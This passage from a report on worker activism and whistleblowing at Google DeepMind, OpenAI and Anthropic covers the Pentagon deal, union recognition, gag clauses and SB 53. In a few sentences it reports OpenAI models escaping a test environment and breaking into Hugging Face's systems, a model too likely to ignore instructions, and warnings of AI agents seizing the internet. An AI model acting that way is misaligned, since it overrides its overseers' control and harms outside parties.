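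On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its principles the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance, which had ruled out some projects in advance. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement and later told staff that the principles had not changed. Turner objected that the new test, whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, leaves the company free to decide each case as it comes up.

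### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

Military work was especially contentious at DeepMind. Turner writes that Google bought the laboratory in 2014 on an explicit promise never to use its AI for military purposes. In 2018, DeepMind and its founders signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that in May 2024, 200 DeepMind staff, about 5 percent, signed a letter urging Google to give up its military contracts.

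Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, while OpenAI and xAI accepted. In late April, more than 580 Google employees, including 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. Over 100 DeepMind staff signed a separate letter against using their research for weapons. Google signed the agreement hours after the larger letter, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

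The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks. It states that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, *Fortune*, 2026). Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Google cannot see what the military does with Gemini on a network cut off from the internet, so it would be unlikely to learn of a breach of these limits.

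Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A spokeswoman said the company still supported the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight. Google had also withdrawn from a $100 million drone swarm competition after an internal ethics review. Such a review works best when a contract has an obvious purpose, and it can do little about an agreement that allows every lawful use and does not require the customer to report any of them.

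### One scientist's search for leverage

Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In January he had begun a campaign against Google's cloud contracts with US immigration agencies, and he widened it in late February, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies. He decided that Google had learned to cope with petitions and sit-ins and would not much mind losing 100 research engineers. He believed that AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so perhaps ten of them, or even one, would be enough.

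Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a Gemini leader, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act, and several senior employees privately promised to support him if he confronted Pichai. Turner also persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. In March the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief had added to their doubts. The 2018 protest was therefore still making negotiations harder for Google eight years later.

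Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal to give Dean something specific to ask for. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-person review body, including two people from Google's cloud business, to advise on contracts. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but all AI employees would learn of this in a yearly report. The proposal offered a right to consultation, backed by some publicity inside the company. Staff would not have elected the members, and the body could not have blocked the Pentagon agreement.

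Dean did not take up the idea. Hassabis asked Turner to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. After Google signed, Turner resigned. Dean left in August to found a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). There is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon.

A coalition built around one person is quick to assemble, but it ends if that person declines. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave. He may be right, but Pichai could have heard such a threat and signed anyway, so the episode does not show whether an ultimatum from a star researcher would work.

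### The DeepMind union campaign

In Britain, DeepMind staff started organising after Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. Many joined the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU). These members then voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98 percent were in favour. Only CWU members took part, so the result is weak evidence of their colleagues' views. The Next Web describes it more broadly as a vote of DeepMind's UK workers and dates it to April 2026. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) places it in May and does not give the number of voters.

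In early May, the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly and gave it ten working days to reply. They had four main demands:

- Google should end the use of its AI by the Israeli and US militaries.
- It should restore its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.
- It should create an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Individual employees should have the right to refuse to work on a project for moral reasons.

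A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company valued "constructive dialogue with employees" and that no vote to unionise had taken place. On 19 May DeepMind refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes the company as declining a request to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". None of the four demands mentions these subjects, but they are the ones on which British law can force an employer to negotiate.

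The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that Google had left the talks to its personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides recognition disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in *Wired*. Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees both for and against a union. At the start of December the organisers expected a ballot soon, but no date had been set.

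The size of the group is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that the application covers roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would negotiate for all 1,200 people in the London office. Most likely, 1,200 is everyone in the office and 1,000 is the part the unions have asked to bargain for. The CAC's decision on the bargaining unit would settle the number. Either way, the group would exclude most of DeepMind's staff. In 2024, 200 signatories made up only 5 percent of the laboratory, which implies a total of about 4,000.

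While the unions were asking for independent oversight, Google moved its own reviewers, DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team, to its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The article also reports fears that the team will lose access and independence.

### How a British union wins recognition

The procedure comes from the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier for unions to use. The CAC first checks that at least 10 percent of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit are union members, so the DeepMind unions would need about 100 members in a unit of 1,000. Previously, unions also had to show at this stage that a majority of workers in the unit would probably support recognition.

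The employer and the unions then try to agree on who belongs in the bargaining unit. If they can't, the CAC decides, mainly on whether the unit is compatible with effective management. UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, who are organising through the same CWU branch, reached this stage in the autumn, when they and the company that formally employs them could not agree about including managers. The CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and a decision by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). DeepMind and the unions could have a similar argument about research leads who supervise a few colleagues.

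If most people in the unit are already union members, the CAC can order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise the workers vote. Under the old rule, the unions needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 percent of the unit. The 2025 act removed the second requirement. If 600 people in a unit of 1,200 vote, 301 votes can now win recognition, whereas the unions would previously have needed 480. The organisers still hope more than half the office will vote, because Google could easily dismiss the union as unrepresentative if it won with a small turnout.

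Since 30 October 2026, unions have also had a right of access to workplaces. A union asks the employer for access, and if they cannot agree, the CAC can set the terms. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that employers that keep refusing face fines of up to £500,000. Unions can use this access to meet and recruit staff but not to organise strikes.

On 2 November Google agreed, without waiting for an order, to let Prospect, a union for professionals, hold recruitment sessions in its UK offices, where more than 7,000 people work. Prospect hopes to sign up enough of them to seek recognition. If Google quickly recognised Prospect for its whole UK workforce, that might block the DeepMind staff's attempt to have the CWU and Unite recognised, because the CAC normally cannot accept an application that covers workers for whom the employer already recognises another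 union. There is no sign that Google plans to do this, and the access agreement is not recognition.

### What a win would oblige Google to discuss

The 1992 act limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add other subjects. American law also requires bargaining over other terms and conditions of employment. Even a unanimous ballot would not oblige Google to discuss its work for the Pentagon. If the two sides can't agree on how to negotiate, the CAC can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce. Google would then have to meet the unions and discuss their claims, but it could still reject them.

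The unions can try to get further by agreement. Prospect wants a say in how Google introduces AI, which an employer may accept because AI affects the staff's own work. The employees who spoke to Steinhorn said DeepMind's managers worry about losing researchers. The managers might concede some form of ethical review to keep them. But Google would be free to refuse. It has already argued that staff may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts they work on.

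The right to refuse a project has the best chance of supporting a trade dispute, because it concerns the employee's own work. In 1977, BBC technicians threatened to stop the satellite broadcast of football's FA Cup final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, so the law did not protect their action. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have had a trade dispute if it had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. In 1982, a judge in the House of Lords warned that a union cannot turn any political objection into an employment dispute simply by demanding a clause about it. DeepMind staff who had to adapt a model for choosing targets would therefore have a stronger case than colleagues who objected to a contract they did not work on.

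A right to refuse might also protect researchers' consciences without changing what Google builds. A technician can decline to connect one broadcast, but a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning for schools and hospitals also improves it for the Pentagon, because Gemini is a general-purpose model. One DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". To keep their work away from the military, researchers might have to refuse to work on Gemini at all, which Google would be very unlikely to accept. An independent body with power over contracts would do more, but it is also much further from the pay, hours and holidays that unions usually bargain over.

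### Research strikes and the threat to leave

DeepMind staff in several countries have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work that they expect to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, but could continue other tasks. As with any strike by AI researchers, the harm to Google would come slowly. It could still be serious because, according to an August report by Axios, Gemini 3.5 Pro was already months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models.

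The tactic is hard to detect because many experiments fail anyway. This protects people who take part, but it also means that they cannot be sure their colleagues are doing the same. In Britain a union does not need recognition to call a strike, but it does need a trade dispute, a ballot of its members and advance notice to the employer. An official strike therefore could not be secret, and Google could withhold pay from people who did only part of their job. Researchers who quietly slowed down without a ballot would be breaking their contracts.

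Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer, told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes", but added that she was not saying one was close. A strike by the engineers who run the systems would hurt sooner than a strike by researchers, but many of those engineers may work outside DeepMind's London office.

London researchers are also less free to leave than their American colleagues. DeepMind has used contracts that keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). California, where Google is based, does not enforce such terms. A year away is a long time in AI research, so the clause makes resigning harder for the researcher, though Google still loses their skills. In Hirschman's terms, when exit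 is harder, people have more reason to use voice, meaning to push for change from within. This may help explain why the first serious union campaign at a leading AI laboratory started in London.

### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime ban on criticism

Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She learned about Nimbus there and became more troubled by it during her maternity leave. After she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Gaza and asked to discuss the contract at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She says that when she shared news articles containing the word "genocide" on internal channels, the company deleted them for aggressive language.

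*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer stopped working the day after the Pentagon agreement became public, by combining sick leave with holiday. She had also helped with the union campaign, which lost a committed supporter when she resigned on 20 October.

Liguori then disclosed that her contract barred her for life from criticising the company. She had expected that Google might fire her for her activism, but the prospect of a lawsuit frightened her more. Other DeepMind staff in London checked their contracts and found the same clause. Dozens discussed it in a special group, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* report.

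Under British law, such clauses cannot prevent an employee from making a protected disclosure about, for example, a crime or a danger to someone's health. But a researcher who thinks a lawful military contract is immoral may not qualify for this protection, and it was unclear whether Google could enforce the clause against them. The clause can still keep employees quiet, since few want to test it in court against one of the world's richest companies.

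Google gave way in stages. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that by 5 November the company had dropped the restriction for new employees but left existing contracts unchanged. An executive then told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. By December, according to Steinhorn, it was considering changing the old contracts too. Until it does, employees on those contracts have to rely on a promise that managers could withdraw.

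Liguori had argued about Nimbus inside the company for about eight months without changing its position. Her disclosure won a concession within about two weeks, probably because the clause was embarrassing to defend and easy to give up. Google did not change its military contracts, but former employees can now speak more freely about them, and the publicity may have made managers more cautious with the union.

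### Why the gain of 2018 did not last

In 2018, Google could leave Maven and lose only one contract. By 2026, several competitors had accepted similar Pentagon terms, and the government's treatment of Anthropic had shown that refusing could be expensive. Managers could now argue that refusing would put much more of Google's business at risk.

The staff were also in a weaker position. The letter against the Pentagon agreement had about 1,000 signatures by early May, a quarter of the Maven total, although Alphabet had more than doubled in size. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs and a crackdown on internal communication. She says Google closed many mailing lists and its internal social network, which had helped employees find each other. One DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not heard of the letter. Google's classified work was also harder to follow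 than Maven, because neither staff nor managers at Google could see how the Pentagon used the models.

The weapons pledge that protesters won in 2018 was part of a set of principles Google wrote alone, as company policy, so Google could remove it without anyone else's consent. The people who had signed the petition had no organisation with a right to object, and many had probably left by the time it did.

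A union agreement would be harder to change, but it might not be enough either. British courts normally do not enforce agreements between employers and unions unless the text makes them legally binding. If Google restored its weapons pledge in such an agreement, the unions might still have to rely on strikes and publicity to enforce it. A right to refuse certain work could be stronger, because it can become part of each employee's contract, which Google could not change without that employee's consent.

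## OpenAI and Anthropic: staff letters, resignations and whistleblowing

DeepMind's staff have been organising for almost two years and still have no right to bargain. OpenAI's employees also had no right to bargain in November 2023, but in less than five days they brought back a dismissed chief executive and pushed out most of the directors who had dismissed him.

### Five days in November 2023

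OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It later set up a company to raise money from investors, but the non-profit's board kept control. The board had to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, even if this meant smaller profits.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president that day. On Sunday night the directors chose a new interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

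On Monday the staff published a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and then resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. About 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 by the evening. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him kept a seat.

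Money was one reason to sign. OpenAI had been about to let employees sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value at the start of the year, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. But the workforce had about doubled in 2023, so the signatories must have included many recent recruits with little or nothing to sell.

The board's silence was another reason employees signed, because they had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not explain themselves. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said on a podcast in May 2024 that staff heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that some feared he would retaliate if they opposed him. The few who had not signed were also easy to notice once most of their colleagues had. These explanations could all be true, and the list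 of signatories does not show how much each one mattered.

The threat was believable because the staff would have lost little by carrying it out. Microsoft had offered to match their pay, and they would have continued the same research with the same colleagues. Researchers who want a lab to stop a line of research lack this fallback, because a competitor that offers them jobs will usually want them to continue that work.

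The evidence doesn't establish that the episode was a defeat for safety, though it is often described as one. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, had led to Altman's dismissal. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote that Altman had undermined the board's oversight, including of internal safety procedures. Either way, the staff removed directors whose job was to restrain the company, before knowing why those directors had acted. The staff asked for no safeguard in return and got no seat on the new board. The share sale went ahead a few months later.

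### Vested equity and the price of criticism

Six months later, in May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and never to reveal that they had made the promise. People who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar units they had already earned. This is harsher than losing unvested equity, because employees lose pay for work they have already done.

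Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, refused to sign, though he believed this would cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth. His refusal left him free to talk about the agreement, which people who had signed could not safely do.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within about a week of the first report, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

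This is one of the clearest successes for staff at an AI company. OpenAI changed a written policy within days, and the change applied to people who had already left. It was also an easy concession, since OpenAI had never used the clause and wanted to keep recruiting. The change did not bind other companies, and Google DeepMind still had a lifetime ban on criticism in its London contracts more than two years later.

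Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

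1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of its risks, or take away vested benefits from critics.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
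4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern have failed.

The fourth demand was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other ways of raising a concern had failed. But without it, a company could answer every internal complaint, change nothing and still forbid employees to take their complaints further.

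### What California now protects

California turned part of this into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies, including the leading labs, that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a dangerous loss of control over a model. They protect a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the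 model doing something on the act's list, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

Suppose a safety tester in San Francisco discovers that her company skipped a test it had promised in its published safety framework. She can report this to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish her for reporting, and no contract can take away her right to do so. If the company and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, it must also let her report anonymously inside the company and update her monthly on its investigation.

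If the company dismisses a whistleblower, she can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for an urgent court order while the case continues, and if she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

SB 53 would not protect her if she took the same facts to a newspaper or an independent research group. It might not cover a colleague who trains models, even if he saw the danger first, because assessing risk is not his job. He would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law. SB 53 therefore meets part of the first two demands in the 2024 letter but very little of the last two.

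The best-known federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a serious danger that a company has failed to deal with. A worker fired for reporting could get the job back with double back pay. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

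Federal law could also weaken California's protections. Anthropic drafted a federal AI bill that leaked in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it stronger than a similar bill in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Such a bill could remove SB 53's whistleblower rules without replacing them.

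### Letters during the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, supporting Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. They asked their managers not to let the military use their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They worried that the Pentagon would tell each company that its competitors were about to give in, and hoped to make this harder by showing where staff at the two companies stood.

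OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of that month. Altman soon admitted that the company had rushed, and OpenAI added wording about surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement in March. The letter did not prevent the deal, and staff pressure was at most part of the reason for the new wording, since customers were also complaining loudly.

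At Anthropic, managers and many researchers wanted similar limits. The researchers' views may have mattered more later, when the company tried to settle the dispute. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that these views complicated Anthropic's efforts to strike a deal with the Pentagon. If so, they made it harder for managers to retreat from a position they had already taken. Preventing such a retreat is easier than persuading managers to take a new position.

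### A petition that the bosses signed

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

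The signatories asked for less than a pause. They wanted the means to slow down later and did not say when anyone should use them. Those means would presumably include ways to check that a competitor had slowed down too.

According to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), the petition had 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 28 July. The total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

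The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reported in *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used their official accounts to endorse the idea of a US government mechanism to regulate the pace of AI development. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed it the same day, arguing that talk of doom and centralised control was itself more dangerous. Other critics suspected that the leading companies wanted to use regulation to change the rules of the competition.

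Anthropic's staff took little risk by signing a petition that their chief executive had also signed. Meta's staff took more risk, since Zuckerberg opposed it. But the signatories did not threaten to withhold anything, and they asked nothing of their employers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, came closest to making a request when he wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. This could be legally difficult, because companies that agree to slow down together may violate competition law.

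The petition showed publicly that many senior people at competing companies wanted an option to slow down, so a company can no longer easily claim that only outsiders want one. The government has not clearly given the signatories what they asked for. In late September, executives of the leading companies met President Donald Trump and signed a voluntary pledge to regulate themselves on safety, which he called "morally binding", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Self-regulation by American companies is very different from an international system for controlling the pace of AI research.

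### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researcher argued that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they are under, not that it was fake. In his view, researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities.

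Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He gave up his Anthropic equity but still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he predicted that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He had no particular misconduct to report and was mostly giving an informed opinion about where the industry was heading, although the press called him a whistleblower.

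The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Several other Anthropic employees also supported Coxon.

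Their support made it much harder to dismiss the resignation as the view of one unhappy employee. Employers often suggest that a departing critic was poorly informed, but Anthropic could hardly do so when the head of the relevant research agreed with him. Their support also showed that, at least on this occasion, Anthropic's staff could say alarming things in public and keep their jobs.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's statement when he resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Soon afterwards, Amodei called for slower AI development, warning that large numbers of AI agents outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months, according to *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*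 (CBS News, 2026).

Amodei had signed the July petition six weeks before Coxon resigned, which weakens the case that Coxon changed Amodei's mind. paddo also points out that Amodei's published plan was to keep building. The resignation drew enormous attention and led senior people to put numbers on their fears, but it has no clear link to any decision by Anthropic to delay, drop or redesign a model. Coxon didn't ask for such a decision, so managers had no specific demand to accept or refuse.

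### Did researchers change OpenAI's politics?

Some OpenAI employees told Curi that, by staying, they helped move the company from opposing regulation and candidates who supported it towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Brockman also scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

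An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate and considers this good, but that its policy depends on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly that technology is improving. People close to the companies gave a third explanation, that executives now expect some regulation and would prefer to shape it.

The researchers' account is believable because they are scarce and expensive to replace. The best-paid have been offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. This source had no reason to flatter them but may have wanted someone to blame for the company's change of position. A White House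 official, by contrast, called OpenAI an incredible partner.

Brockman's decision to drop his planned donation is the best evidence of the researchers' influence, because staff had publicly objected to that specific plan. But outsiders were also criticizing the political group, and nobody has shown that he would have donated if his staff had kept quiet. The change on state bills is harder to attribute to the researchers, since it came after months of security incidents that had alarmed politicians and the public as well as staff.

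### Three dismissals and another resignation

On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. It did not name them. The *Wall Street Journal* identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to *The Straits Times*. The *Journal* also reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct that broke "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

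All three had recently written about AI safety on X. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 percent, and Wang had warned about the rush towards AI that improves itself. Three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The timing made retaliation easy to suspect but does not prove it. Many OpenAI employees had voiced similar fears and kept their jobs. A company that handles dangerous models also has good reasons to control who receives information about them. OpenAI did not say what the three had shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were trying to warn someone or had been careless in a normal collaboration.

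If the newspaper's account is right, SB 53 would probably not have protected the disclosure, even if it had concerned a catastrophic risk, because an outside research organisation is not among the recipients the act lists. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with such an organisation as well as with regulators. After the dismissals, an employee who wants to warn of a catastrophic risk has more reason to go to the attorney general, or to keep quiet.

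By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. In September, for example, it had cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model, which it found unreliable and too likely to ignore instructions. Robinson's criticism matters because outsiders rely on such reports to judge whether a model is safe. It would be more useful if he could publish which findings, if any, managers had softened or ignored.

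### Should people who worry about safety leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, published an open letter to AI researchers titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio (2026) argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and thought it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that one company or country must win because only it can be trusted. He also admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He said he was not judging those who stayed, but asked them to think honestly about whether they wanted to be part of the companies' effort.

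Bengio conceded that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. Some researchers stay because they expect someone less careful to replace them. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, found this belief common among his former colleagues there. They feel they can either stop and be replaced or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

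The replacement argument is stronger for some jobs than others. A company that loses a pretraining researcher slows down somewhat until it hires another, but one that loses a safety researcher may release its next model just as soon, with less testing. Bengio was appealing to people who prioritise safety, many of whom do safety research. Hirschman's declining school lost its most demanding parents in the same way. A mass departure could still be effective if the company could not release models without these people, but no American law prohibits such releases.

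Amodei's defence of Anthropic later that month offers a different answer to Bengio, though he may not have intended it as one. He calls the company's strategy a race to the top, meaning that a careful company at the frontier can set standards that its competitors have to match. As evidence, he said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control, according to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”*. A four-month delay is a substantial sacrifice in this industry. Because management made that decision, it supports the case for having a careful company at the frontier but shows little about what any one employee achieves by staying there.

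Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI partly because they disagreed about how to develop AI safely, and they built one of its strongest competitors. Supporters can say that this gave the world a more careful lab, and critics can say that it added another competitor to the AI race. Both may be true, so anyone who leaves a lab for safety reasons should consider how their next job will affect the race.

By contrast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He went to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Few jobs offer more direct influence over what a model is like, but this one does not include a say in whether or how fast Anthropic builds the next model.

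Benton chose a middle course, leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He wants companies to disclose more about how fast their models are improving, report near misses and let outsiders check their safety work. He doubts politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. Former lab employees know which questions to ask, although METR still depends on the companies for access. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit lab he founded to build safer AI. He told readers that it needed people like them, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio therefore has an interest in the outcome, but LawZero also offers some of those who leave a place to work.

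The case for having informed people inside AI labs may become stronger. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a November *Axios* report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies' most capable internal models can be safely released. According to the report, they are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, or whether to train them at all. Keeping a dangerous model internal would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but customers and independent testers would never see it, and almost everyone who could warn about it would work for the company that built it.

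## Whether AI researchers could bargain over what they build

The researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and the colleagues who publicly agreed with them, had no right to make either company negotiate. In November the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that employees of AI companies should unionise. If unions at several companies refused the same work together, managers would find it harder to argue that a competitor would do it anyway, according to Steinhorn (2026), in *Can “Superintelligence” Researcher Unions Decentralize AI Power?*

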